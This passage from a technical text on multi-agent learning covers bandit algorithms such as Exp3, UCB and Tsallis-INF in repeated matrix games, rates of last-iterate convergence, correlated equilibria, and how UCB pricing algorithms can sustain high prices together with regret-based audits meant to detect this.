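In Matching Pennies, each player chooses Heads or Tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses Heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose the row player wants to match the column player's action, the column player wants a mismatch, and both use exponential weights with full feedback, multiplying each action's weight by exp(0.1 × payoff) after every round. The row player starts with a 60% chance of Heads and the column player with 50%, so the column player moves towards Tails. After about 16 rounds, the column player plays Heads 39% of the time and the row player has fallen to 50%. Because the column player still favours Tails, the row player keeps moving towards Tails and reaches 38% Heads after about 32 rounds. The column player moves towards Heads, and the row player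 follows. After about 64 rounds, they have completed a cycle, with the column player back at 50% Heads but the row player at 63%, farther from equilibrium than when they started.

A short calculation shows that they move outward in every round. Let X be the logarithm of the ratio between the row player's weights for Heads and Tails, and let Y be the same quantity for the column player. With step size η, each round adds 2η tanh(Y/2) to X and subtracts 2η tanh(X/2) from Y. Now consider

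F = ln cosh(X/2) + ln cosh(Y/2),

which is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. To first order, the changes in X and Y alter F by η tanh(X/2) tanh(Y/2) and by minus the same amount, so they cancel. Since F is strictly convex, a step along which its slope is zero must increase it. Smaller steps give a slower spiral, and in the limit of very small steps the players follow closed loops.

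The averages can still converge because the players spend time on all sides of the equilibrium. The strategies themselves can cycle or even behave chaotically in zero-sum games. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem for mirror descent and follow-the-regularised-leader, two large families of algorithms that include Exp3 and Tsallis-INF.

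O'Donoghue and colleagues observed similar behaviour under bandit feedback. They ran several algorithms in self-play at Rock-Paper-Scissors, with the same noise, 1,000-round matches and 100 runs as in their head-to-head comparison. They added up the absolute difference between the expected payoff and the value of the game in each round, and measured how far each player's strategy was from playing each move with equal probability. Two copies of Exp3 oscillated around the equilibrium, with each sometimes winning and sometimes losing on average. This total grew linearly for Exp3, and the players' distance from equilibrium levelled off. Matrix UCB and K-learning approached equilibrium fairly quickly, and Thompson sampling also did well.

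Exp3 approached the equilibrium, though slowly, against an opponent that always best responds. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, such an opponent can exploit any strategy except playing each move with equal probability, so a learner with low regret has to move towards that strategy. Another copy of Exp3 exploits deviations more slowly.

The experiment matters for matrix UCB because the algorithm's regret bound does not imply convergence to equilibrium. The bound is on Nash-value regret, and the two players' Nash-value regrets always sum to zero. Both can therefore be zero while the players are far from equilibrium, for example if both always play Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors. *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves a bound of order √(mkT), up to logarithmic factors, for matrix UCB in self-play, but its regret measure also reduces to Nash-value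 regret in a two-player zero-sum game.

### Single-player UCB against itself

UCB1 has no general guarantee in self-play. It can fail in very simple games, such as one where Up is better than Down for the row player and Left is better than Right for the column player.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 1 |
| **Down** | −1 | 0 |

Suppose both players use UCB1 with noiseless payoffs and break ties in the listed order. Both try their first action and then their second, and earn 0 each time. Their averages stay equal, so each player keeps choosing the action it has used less. The players alternate between (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) forever. Neither discovers that its first action is better, and each has an external regret of T/2.

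In Rock-Paper-Scissors, two such copies of UCB1 tie every round and cycle through the three actions. Their average strategies are exactly at equilibrium after every third round, while their current strategies always have a duality gap of 2, the largest possible. The averages match the equilibrium only because it is uniform. If Rock won 2 instead of 1 against Scissors, the equilibrium probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, but the two copies would still use each action a third of the time, and the duality gap of their average strategies would stay near 2/3.

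These failures depend on the two copies moving in lockstep, which random tie-breaking or noisy payoffs would disrupt. They therefore show the risk of testing an algorithm against an identical copy without noise, rather than how UCB1 usually behaves.

Programs that look ahead in simultaneous-move games can run a separate bandit algorithm for each player at each position they search. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), which adapts the game-playing program AlphaZero to this setting, cites a 2009 result by Shafiei and colleagues that separate UCB learners do not always converge to a Nash equilibrium. The paper contrasts them with Exp3 and regret matching, which do converge in zero-sum matrix games.

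This convergence concerns average play, so play can still oscillate as O'Donoghue and colleagues observed. In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013) proved that the search approaches an approximate equilibrium of the whole game if the algorithm at each position has nearly no regret and explores enough. They confirmed this in experiments with Exp3 and regret matching on random games and on games chosen to be difficult. A search program can choose its final move based on how often it played each move during the search, so cycling need not harm that choice.

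### Tsallis-INF in self-play

Ito and colleagues showed in 2025 that two Tsallis-INF learners can do much better than the usual √T bound if the equilibrium is pure or nearly pure. Each player's regret is at most of order

c₁ log T + √(c₂T),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. In one version of the bound, c₂ is the number of actions that the two players use in equilibrium, minus 2. If the game has several equilibria, the count uses one with as many actions as possible. The constant c₁ adds up 1/gap over the unused actions, where an action's gap is what a player loses by choosing it against an opponent at equilibrium. It measures how hard it is to rule these actions out.

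In Rock-Paper-Scissors, both players use all three actions, so c₂ = 4 and the theorem does not improve the rate. If the game has a unique pure equilibrium, each player uses one action, so c₂ = 0 and regret is logarithmic. The proof for this case is short.

1. Compare each player with its equilibrium action. In the sum of the two regrets, the payoffs received cancel, as they did in the derivation above. What remains is G, the expected total of the gaps of all the actions the players used.
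2. Let Ω be the sum of 1/gap over both players' worse actions. The regret inequality from the earlier PSMR proof, combined with Cauchy–Schwarz as before, shows that the two regrets add up to at most 19√(GΩ(1 + ln T)).
3. Since this sum equals G, we have G ≤ 19√(GΩ(1 + ln T)), and therefore G ≤ 361Ω(1 + ln T).

Regret can be high only if the players often use bad actions, but doing so would incur more regret than the algorithm's guarantee allows. With two actions per player and both gaps equal to 0.5, the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the ordinary √T bound only after about 900,000 rounds. Logarithmic growth is unavoidable in general, because Ito and colleagues prove that for any set of gaps up to 1/4, there is a game in which every reasonable algorithm has regret of at least order Ω log T, even if one program controls both players.

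The current strategies also converge when there is a unique pure equilibrium. Ito and colleagues show that the expected square root of the duality gap in round t is of order (log t)/√t, so in most matches the gap is of order (log t)²/t. The average gap over all matches could be as large as order (log t)/√t, because a few matches may have much larger gaps.

A designer can also use Tsallis-INF to find the pure equilibrium by taking each player's most-used action. The resulting pair is the equilibrium with probability at least 3/4 after a number of rounds proportional to Ω divided by the smallest gap, and repeating the procedure raises that probability. The method may take up to about √m times as many rounds as the best algorithm that controls both players, where m is the larger of the two players' action counts. Ito and colleagues ran 512 trials per setting in a game with 256 actions per player,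 and their results were consistent with this √m factor.

Their main experiment used a game whose mixed equilibrium gets closer to a pure one as the match gets longer. The payoffs for a match of a million rounds are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 0.03 |
| **Down** | 0.99 | 0.02 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Up 97% of the time and the column player chooses Right 99% of the time. Each observed payoff is 1 or −1, and the table gives its average. For a game of T rounds, T^(−1/3) replaces the 0.01 on which these numbers are based, and the theorem then predicts regret of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, instead of √T. Over a million rounds, this is 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

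Ito and colleagues did 512 runs of Tsallis-INF, Exp3 and UCB1 at each match length. They report that regret grew at close to the predicted rates, T^(1/3) for Tsallis-INF and √T for Exp3. UCB1's regret was also consistent with theory, but its bound of order T holds for any algorithm. The Tsallis-INF result supports the theorem, but each match length used a different game, so it does not imply that regret grows like T^(1/3) in any fixed game.

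### How fast current strategies can converge

Last-iterate convergence is the convergence of the players' current strategies. When the players see only their own payoffs, it is necessarily slower in the worst case than the convergence of their average strategies. Fiegel and colleagues prove this with the following game, restated in terms of the row player's payoffs. Each entry is the probability that the row player earns 1 instead of 0.

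| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1/3 + ε | 2/3 − ε |
| **Down** | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose ε is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the row player doesn't know which. In equilibrium, it should play Up 51.5% of the time if ε is 0.01 and 48.5% if ε is −0.01. The column player should play Left and Right equally often in both cases. But then Up and Down each earn 1/2 whatever ε is, so the row player can learn nothing about ε from its payoffs.

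If the column player instead chooses Left with probability 1/2 + δ, Up earns 1/2 − δ/3 + 2δε on average. Up's average payoff differs by 0.04δ between the two possible games. The difference is 0.02 if the column player always chooses Left, but only 0.0004 if δ is 0.01, so the row player needs about 2,500 times as many observations to detect it. The closer the column player gets to equilibrium, the less the row player learns from each round about its own equilibrium strategy.

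This conflict limits the rate. Suppose the duality gap shrinks like T^(−r). Then δ can be at most of order T^(−r), and the row player must be able to determine the sign of an ε of that order. The relevant payoff difference is of order δε, or T^(−2r), and detecting it takes about T^(4r) rounds. With only T rounds available, r can be at most 1/4.

The limit is less strict for the expected gap, because the column player can then deviate by a large amount in a few rounds. If it always chooses Left in a randomly selected fraction T^(−r) of the rounds, the expected gap is still of order T^(−r). The row player needs about T^(2r) of these informative rounds and gets T^(1−r), so r can be as high as 1/3.

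Fiegel and colleagues prove that, for p between 0 and 2, (E[gap^p])^(1/p) cannot shrink faster than order T^(−1/(2+p)) in all games. This gives T^(−1/3) for the expected gap and T^(−1/4) for the root-mean-square gap. The second limit also applies to guarantees that hold with high probability. Later papers therefore quote the theorem with different exponents. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives T^(−1/3), while papers concerned with high-probability guarantees give T^(−1/4).

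Both limits are for the hardest games, so they don't conflict with the faster convergence of Tsallis-INF when there is a unique pure equilibrium.

### Algorithms that make current strategies converge

In 2023, Cai and colleagues obtained the first convergence rates for players who see only their own payoffs. Their method achieved T^(−1/6) in expectation and T^(−1/8) with high probability. In June 2025, they improved the high-probability rate to T^(−1/5) by turning average strategies into current ones.

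The reduction runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background for each player. In phase t, each player uses the average of the first t strategies that its background algorithm has produced, so the players' current strategies are the averages already known to converge. However, each background algorithm needs the payoffs its actions would have earned against the latest strategy from the opponent's background algorithm, and the opponent is playing an average instead.

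The player can solve this problem because average payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. Suppose the opponent's background algorithm proposes Rock in the first phase and Paper in the second. The opponent then plays each half the time in the second phase. Rock, Paper and Scissors earn 0, 1 and −1 in the first phase, and −0.5, 0.5 and 0 on average in the second. Doubling the second set and subtracting the first gives −1, 0 and 1, which are the payoffs against Paper. In general, the player recovers the payoffs against the proposal in phase t by multiplying the average payoffs in that phase by t and subtracting t − 1 times those in the previous phase.

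With full feedback, each phase lasts one round and the reduction achieves a rate of 1/T. Under bandit feedback, the player must estimate the payoffs, and multiplying by t magnifies the errors, so the phases must become longer, which slows convergence. Maiti and colleagues adapted the reduction to achieve T^(−1/4), but their players observe the expected payoff of their mixed strategies instead of the payoff of the actions drawn from them, so the two results are not directly comparable.

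Fiegel and colleagues' own method for reaching their limits uses random numbers that the two players share. In most rounds, both play their current estimates of the equilibrium, and in the rest, both explore with Exp3-IX and update those estimates. For the best rate in expectation, the probability of exploring in round t is t^(−1/3), so by round one million it has fallen to 1% and the players have explored about 15,000 times. Fiegel and colleagues consider the method impractical because the players have to coordinate and still compute averages.

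In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026), the players need no shared random numbers, and each follows four steps.

1. Draw an action from the current strategy and observe its loss.
2. Divide the loss by the action's probability, as Exp3 does.
3. Add a term that pulls the strategy towards even randomisation.
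4. Take a small step that reduces the resulting estimate of the loss, and use the new strategy in the next round.

In Matching Pennies, a strong enough pull turns the outward spiral into an inward one. In games with a different equilibrium, the pull also shifts the point the players converge to, so it has to weaken over time. Fiegel and colleagues reduce its strength roughly as t^(−1/4) and the step size as t^(−3/4).

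The pull comes from the log-barrier −Σ ln pₐ, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The barrier also determines how far the strategy moves in each step and limits this movement even when a rare action produces a very large loss estimate. The method achieves the best possible rate, T^(−1/4) up to logarithms, with high probability in all rounds at once.

The guarantee has large constants, which Fiegel and colleagues do not compute in full. They expect the algorithm to do better in practice. For Rock-Paper-Scissors at 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap for about the first ten billion rounds, even with a favourable choice of the undetermined constant, so it does not help predict play in a match of ordinary length.

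*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends the rate of T^(−1/4) to games in which the players' actions also determine which payoff table they face next. The result requires that the players can reach every table from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever strategies they use. The algorithm also learns to best respond to any opponent whose strategy converges, rather than always aiming for equilibrium.

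Seeing the opponent's actions removes the conflict behind the slower rates. In the game with the unknown ε, a row player who sees the column player's actions could record its payoffs against Left and Right separately, and so learn about ε even if the column player chose both equally often. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) develops an algorithm for this setting that achieves a rate of T^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) also obtains the best possible dependence on the number of actions.

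Abe and colleagues studied Thompson sampling with one program controlling both players. They compared it with matrix UCB on both sides and with the algorithm from *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence*. They used six types of game, including random games with 25 and 50 actions per player, and ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds for each. Thompson sampling had the smallest total duality gap in all six. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the total of 8.3√T given earlier corresponds to a gap of about 4.15/√t in round t, which would fall to 0.01 after about 172,000 rounds.

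The next table ignores constants and logarithms, so the last column is useful only for comparing rates.

| What approaches equilibrium | What players see | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategies of no-regret learners | Own payoffs | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Current strategies, best possible in expectation | Own payoffs | T^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| Current strategies, best possible with high probability | Own payoffs | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
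| Current strategies, 2025 reduction | Own payoffs | T^(−1/5) | 10¹⁰ |
| Current strategies, 2023 method with high probability | Own payoffs | T^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
| Current strategies, informed algorithms | Payoffs and opponent's actions | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |

### When to use averages

A designer who wants to compute an equilibrium should normally run two no-regret learners and keep the average of their strategies. This needs only a running total for each action. Averaging the probabilities is better than counting the actions played, because it avoids the extra noise from the random draws. The final strategy of Exp3 is a poor substitute for the average, since it depends on where in a cycle the match ended.

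Averages are also enough to predict total payoffs in a long match. Two no-regret learners each earn close to the value of the game per round, whether or not their strategies settle. Matrix UCB's per-round lead over Exp3 in 1,000-round matches must therefore shrink towards zero in much longer matches, if the payoffs stay within a known range.

Last-iterate convergence matters when the current strategy itself has to be good. An operator may want to stop training at any time and deploy the latest strategy, or need a system to be hard to exploit throughout its use. It also matters when averaging is impractical. Fiegel and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to average strategies represented by neural networks.

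This property can be a disadvantage for a learner judged by its return. If the gap in round t is of order t^(−1/4), the total gap over T rounds, which bounds the players' combined regret, is of order T^(3/4). Over a million rounds this is about 42,000, ignoring other constants, whereas the usual regret bound is of order 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that the opponent runs a compatible algorithm. For a zero-sum match against an unknown opponent, a low regret bound is more useful than a guarantee that the strategies will converge in self-play.

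## Predicting play between learners when interests partly coincide

In zero-sum games, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach equilibrium and predict what the players earn. In other games, average strategies can give the wrong payoffs. Suppose the players in the earlier coordination game, where both earn 1 for matching, switch between Left and Right together every round. Each player's average strategy is an even mixture, which would earn 1/2 per round if they mixed independently, but they earn 1 because they always match. Predicting payoffs therefore requires the joint frequencies of play, meaning how often each pair of actions occurs.

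### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from known joint probabilities and privately recommends to each player its own action. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player could earn more on average by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play one fixed action. They form a correlated equilibrium if neither player could gain even by changing its action after hearing the recommendation. For the row player, the two conditions are

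coarse correlated: E[u(a, b)] ≥ E[u(a′, b)] for every action a′

correlated: E[u(a, b) | a] ≥ E[u(a′, b) | a] for every recommendation a and every action a′.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hartline shows that the three differ with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a tie costs each player 6. If a mediator chooses evenly between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors), each player averages 0. A player who always played Rock instead would also average 0, and always playing Paper or Scissors would do worse because it would sometimes tie, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Paper knows that the opponent has been told to play Scissors and should switch to Rock. Choosing evenly among all six pairs without a tie is a correlated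 equilibrium and also averages 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomise evenly and independently, tie a third of the time and average −2.

If the mediator picks a round of a match at random and recommends the actions played in it, its recommendations follow the joint frequencies of the players' actions. These frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has external regret, and a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has swap regret. If regret per round only approaches zero, the frequencies approach the corresponding set of equilibria, though the players' current strategies may still cycle. In Hartline's game, for example, two players who take turns best responding to each other cycle through the six untied action pairs forever, and their joint frequencies match the correlated equilibrium above.

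No such general result exists for Nash equilibrium outside zero-sum games. Under standard complexity assumptions, computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in the worst case, so simple learning rules cannot reach one quickly in every game.

### No-regret learners in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which both players always choose L. As noted earlier, each time a player chooses H, their external regret rises by at least 0.3, so the mediator can never recommend H.

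A real learner with external regret R can likewise use H in at most R/0.3 rounds. For the loss-based version of Exp3 with a known match length, expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 167, so it uses H in at most 555 rounds on average, or 5.6% of the match. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 0.6%. Two such learners end up earning about 0.3 per round each, half what they would earn at (H,H).

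### Why two UCB learners can settle on H

Pairs of UCB learners tend to do the opposite. Douglas and colleagues study uninformed learners that record only how often they have used each action and its total payoff. They prove that two identical deterministic learners of this kind always come to prefer H, provided that they try each action at least once. Here, a learner prefers the action with the higher average payoff so far. Identical learners with identical records make the same choice in every round, so each only ever receives 0.6 for H and 0.3 for L, and never finds out that L would earn 1 against H.

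Random tie-breaking can disturb this symmetry in the first round, but with UCB the effect usually doesn't last. Douglas and colleagues use a version whose bonus is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) for an action played n times. A smaller δ means more exploration, and unlike UCB1's, the bonus doesn't grow with time. The table tracks two such learners with δ = 0.5 after a mismatched start. It shows the first player's indices and averages, which are the same as the second player's from the end of round 2.

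| Round | Indices of H and L before the round | Actions | First player's payoff | Averages of H and L afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | H, L | 0 | 0, – |
| 2 | – | L, H | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1.18, 2.18 | L, L | 0.3 | 0, 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.18, 1.48 | L, L | 0.3 | 0, 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.18, 1.21 | L, L | 0.3 | 0, 0.475 |
| 6 | 1.18, 1.06 | H, H | 0.6 | 0.30, 0.475 |
| 7 | 1.13, 1.06 | H, H | 0.6 | 0.40, 0.475 |
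| 8 | 1.08, 1.06 | H, H | 0.6 | 0.45, 0.475 |
| 9 | 1.04, 1.06 | L, L | 0.3 | 0.45, 0.44 |

After two rounds, each player has earned 0 from H and 1 from L, in opposite orders. UCB ignores the order, so from round 3 both players choose the same action. Each further use of L earns 0.3 and lowers its average, and each further use of H earns 0.6. After round 9, H's average is higher, at 0.45 against 0.44, and it stays higher. L's index falls below 0.6 after its twentieth use and H's always stays above 0.6, so each player uses L only 20 times, however long the match lasts.

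The proof for UCB requires δ < exp(−γ²/2), which is about 0.956 when γ = 0.3. With a larger δ, the bonus can be so small that the players never try H again after it earns 0 in the mismatched round.

Douglas and colleagues explain these outcomes with a measure they call synchronicity. For each of a learner's actions, it is the share of the rounds with that action in which the other player chose the same action. Write s for the synchronicity of H and z for that of L. H then averages βs and L averages 1 − (1 − γ)z, so the learner prefers H when

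βs + (1 − γ)z > 1.

With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, the condition is 0.6s + 0.7z > 1. If the two shares are equal, both must exceed 77%.

Predicting which action the learners will prefer requires knowing how often they matched on each action, not just how often they matched overall. Suppose the players have matched in 10 of 12 rounds and each has once played L against H. If all ten matches were on H, then H averages 0.55 and L averages 1. If five were on H and five on L, then H averages 0.5 and L averages 0.42. H looks better only after the learners have played L together.

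L has the higher average for every permitted β and γ if the two players' uses of H are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so a preference for H requires a positive correlation.

UCB's regret guarantee does not cover an opponent whose choices change with the learner's own, so the result for UCB is consistent with regret theory. In a match of 10,000 rounds, each player earns about 6,000 and has an external regret of about 4,000, because always playing L against the other's recorded actions would have earned nearly 10,000. The players are not no-regret learners in this match, so their joint frequencies need not approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Despite their high regret, they earn about twice as much as two no-regret learners.

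### Epsilon-greedy and explore-then-commit

An epsilon-greedy learner chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise plays the action with the highest average payoff. Douglas and colleagues prove that two such learners with constant ε eventually prefer L. Suppose ε is 0.1 and both learners currently prefer H. Each plays H in 95% of rounds, so H averages 0.57 in the long run, while the occasional random L averages 0.965. L's average must therefore eventually overtake H's. L also earns more on average for every other combination of current preferences, so in the end each learner plays H only when exploring, in a fraction ε/2 of rounds.

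This can take a long time when ε is small. If L has averaged 0.3 over 1,000 uses and ε is 0.01, both players can keep preferring H for about 150,000 rounds before enough random uses of L raise its average. Such a pair could look cooperative throughout a shorter tournament match.

Constant randomness does not guarantee this outcome for every algorithm. Douglas and colleagues construct a pair of algorithms that both play H with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd ones. The draws are independent within each round, but both players use L mostly in odd rounds, so their choices are correlated over the whole match. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, H earns an average of 0.74 and L earns 0.57. Their general theorem therefore assumes that both players' probabilities converge.

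The learners' use of plain averages also matters. Q-learning, a related method common in research on pricing, can give recent payoffs a fixed weight, so old experience fades. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, cites work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which Q-learners with constant ε cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if ε is low enough. In Conjeaud's simulations, such learners alternate between phases of mutual H and mutual L, with phases between them that favour one player. A player who raises its ε can lengthen the phases that favour it, but this reduces overall cooperation. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, finds that random payoff shocks that differ between the players make it harder for Q-learners to return to H after a spell of mutual L, because both have to switch at about the same time.

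Explore-then-commit chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds and then always plays the action with the higher average. With one round of exploration, both players commit to H in a quarter of matches, because that is how often both try H. As exploration lengthens, the players' choices look more independent, and the probability that both prefer H falls exponentially. Under Douglas and colleagues' approximation for β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, ten more rounds of exploration divide this probability by about four.

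Extra exploration doesn't have this effect on epsilon-greedy learners whose ε shrinks over time. Douglas and colleagues set ε to ηᵗ in round t, with η just below 1. At first the players choose almost at random, so L looks better and both mostly play it. After that, they choose H only when exploring. Over the whole period, about a quarter of the rounds in which one player chooses H are rounds in which the other does too, so H averages about β/4. L's average falls towards γ, and if γ is below β/4, L eventually looks worse than H. The players then switch to H, but by that time they hardly explore, so they don't discover that L would now earn 1.

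This rough rule predicts L when β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, because β/4 is 0.15. With γ = 0.1, it predicts H. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the boundary lay close to γ = β/4, although it was less sharp when ε shrank quickly. Near the boundary, the same two algorithms can end up at either outcome, depending on their early random choices.

### When the two UCB learners differ

The proofs for deterministic learners assume that the learners run identical algorithms and start together. Douglas and colleagues tested learners without these conditions in matches of 10,000 rounds, drawing β and γ at random for each trial. When the two UCB learners had different values of δ, 41.3% of 73,000 trials ended with both preferring H.

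In a second experiment, the learners had the same δ, but one started between 1 and 99 rounds before the other. While alone, the early learner earned 2β from H and 2γ from L, as if it served the whole market. Both learners ended up preferring H in 37.7% of 71,000 trials. The length of the head start made little difference to this rate, which was 38.6% for delays below 20 rounds and 36.0% for delays of 80 or more.

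These percentages are averages over many games, so they are not the probability of cooperation in any one game. In the experiment with different δ, each combination of parameters gives a fixed outcome, but small changes in the payoffs or in δ can reverse it with no obvious pattern. For two UCB learners that are similar but not identical, simulating the exact pair is more informative than either the theorem or the average.

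### Pricing and noise

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, had earlier found the same effect in UCB pricing algorithms. They proved it for a prisoner's dilemma with two prices and no noise. From the third round onwards, two UCB1 sellers always charge the same price, and the share of rounds with the low price goes to zero. Each seller treats the combined effect of both sellers' simultaneous price changes as the effect of its own.

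In the simulations, two sellers each chose from 91 prices between 0.10 and 1.00. A seller who charges p against a rival's price q sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q units and has no costs. The Nash equilibrium price is 0.4, and the price that maximises joint profit is 0.8. Both sellers used UCB-Tuned for 2 million rounds, with random noise added to each round's profit. The table gives results over 500 simulations.

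| Largest noise in one round's profit | Median price in the last 1,000 rounds | Simulations with prices less than 0.01 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 2.5 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

With noise, the two sellers observe different payoffs even when they charge the same price, so their later choices diverge. Each may then see what a low price earns against a rival's high one. But the high prices persist under a fair amount of noise. A seller earns 0.144 per round at the Nash price and 0.192 at the joint optimum, so noise of up to 0.1 is large compared with the difference. Two epsilon-greedy sellers with ε = 0.01 stayed close to the Nash price at every noise level.

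Hansen and colleagues also looked at the prices of 830 products on Amazon. For products with the steadiest demand, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared, the top two sellers charged higher prices relative to other sellers. This is consistent with their simulations but is weak evidence for the mechanism, since they could not observe the sellers' algorithms or costs.

Douglas and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 prices between 0 and 10, where the Nash price was 3. Without noise, two UCB sellers learned to charge the maximum of 10. With noise, the learned prices were scattered, and UCB generally priced below explore-then-commit. How far prices rose without noise is a poor guide to real markets, because every buyer in this model buys from one of the two sellers, whatever the price.

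### Exp3 in pricing games

The argument for the prisoner's dilemma does not extend to every pricing game. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) shows that when the cheapest seller gets all the buyers, some coarse correlated equilibria include dominated prices, which earn less than some other price whatever the rival charges. Low external regret alone therefore does not rule out such prices.

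Bichler and colleagues obtain a stronger prediction for mean-based learners, which rarely play an action if another would have earned a much higher average payoff against the opponent's past actions. Exp3 has this property when suitably tuned, but UCB doesn't, because it averages an action's payoff only over the rounds in which it played that action.

It has been proved that mean-based learners almost always end up using actions that survive the repeated removal of dominated ones. In price competition, a dominated price's total payoff falls further behind that of a better price by a fixed amount each round, so every learner stops using it. Another price may then become dominated, and the process repeats. In symmetric versions of three standard models of price competition, this leaves only the Nash equilibrium price or prices next to it.

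The result does not help predict play in Stag Hunt, where neither Stag nor Hare is dominated. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Cohen and colleagues that Exp3 converges to a Nash equilibrium in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its action. Common-payoff games are the simplest case. But convergence to an equilibrium does not guarantee that the learners reach the better one.

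Their experiments covered five two-seller markets with 21 prices each, and ten runs of 250,000 rounds per pair of algorithms. They used a version of Exp3 with a fixed exploration rate, because the mean-based versions learn slowly. Their theorem does not cover this version, but it still priced close to the Nash equilibrium, as did epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. Only UCB-Tuned against itself produced high prices, and these varied considerably between runs. Against a different algorithm, UCB-Tuned ended up near the Nash price, with slightly higher prices against epsilon-greedy. The tendency toward high prices was also much weaker with more than three UCB sellers.

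A designer can therefore expect two Exp3 learners to compete in these games. UCB can earn more against a close copy of itself, but that advantage mostly disappears when the opponent uses a different algorithm.

### Is this collusion, and can an audit detect it?

Economists disagree about whether high prices between independent learners amount to collusion. Bichler and colleagues quote Harrington's definition, under which colluding firms reward each other for keeping prices high and punish departures. Two UCB sellers have no such scheme, since neither observes the other's price. Others, including Abada and colleagues, reply that high prices harm consumers regardless of what produces them. Bichler and colleagues use "collusion" in this broader sense.

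*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) describes a standard intuition that high prices require either threats or a seller who fails to maximise its own payoff. The UCB pairs fit the second case, because each seller could earn more against its rival's recorded prices by charging less. Hartline proposes to regulate this failure by checking whether each seller separately responds well to the market it faces. Under this test, a seller is non-competitive whether it commits to a high price deliberately or charges it out of ignorance, so a regulator need not determine which.

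The distinction matters legally because current collusion rules focus on explicit agreements. Douglas and colleagues point out that US courts look for additional evidence such as communication between firms, which is absent here. A rule against using competitors' prices would not prevent the effect either. Firms that buy the same pricing software could end up with high prices even if its designer did not intend this.

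In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed an audit based on regret. The regulator uses a record of a seller's prices and sales to estimate the seller's calibrated regret, a form of swap regret. Since the regulator may not know the seller's costs, the test allows for a range of plausible ones. A seller whose regret is at least twice the target level for every plausible cost fails with high probability. Calibrated regret is useful here because low external regret, a weaker requirement, does not rule out dominated prices.

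If the auditor knew the payoff table, such an audit would easily flag two UCB players at (H,H), whose regret is 0.4 per round. In a real market, the auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 method estimates this from the seller's probability of choosing each price, which must be positive for every price. UCB puts all its probability on one price at a time, so a seller would have to add random exploration to make it auditable. That exploration might itself break the correlation that keeps prices high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, relaxes the requirement that every price have a positive probability, but the seller must still record its price distributions.

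Uncertainty about costs is harder to overcome. Suppose both sellers in Hansen and colleagues' market charge 0.8 and have no costs. Each earns 0.192 per round but could earn 0.256 by charging 0.53, so its regret is 0.064, a third of its profit. If its unit cost were 0.53, however, 0.8 would be its best price and its regret would be zero. A regulator who cannot rule out that cost has to pass the seller. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* also found in experiments that a regulator with very limited knowledge of costs could fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

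## Testing whether an opponent can exploit the learner

In the last two sections, both players adjusted to their own past payoffs. An optimizer is a more dangerous opponent because it knows the learner's algorithm and both players' payoffs, and uses them to plan its actions. It may accept low payoffs early in a match to bring the learner into a state it can exploit later.

### What an optimizer can earn from any no-regret learner

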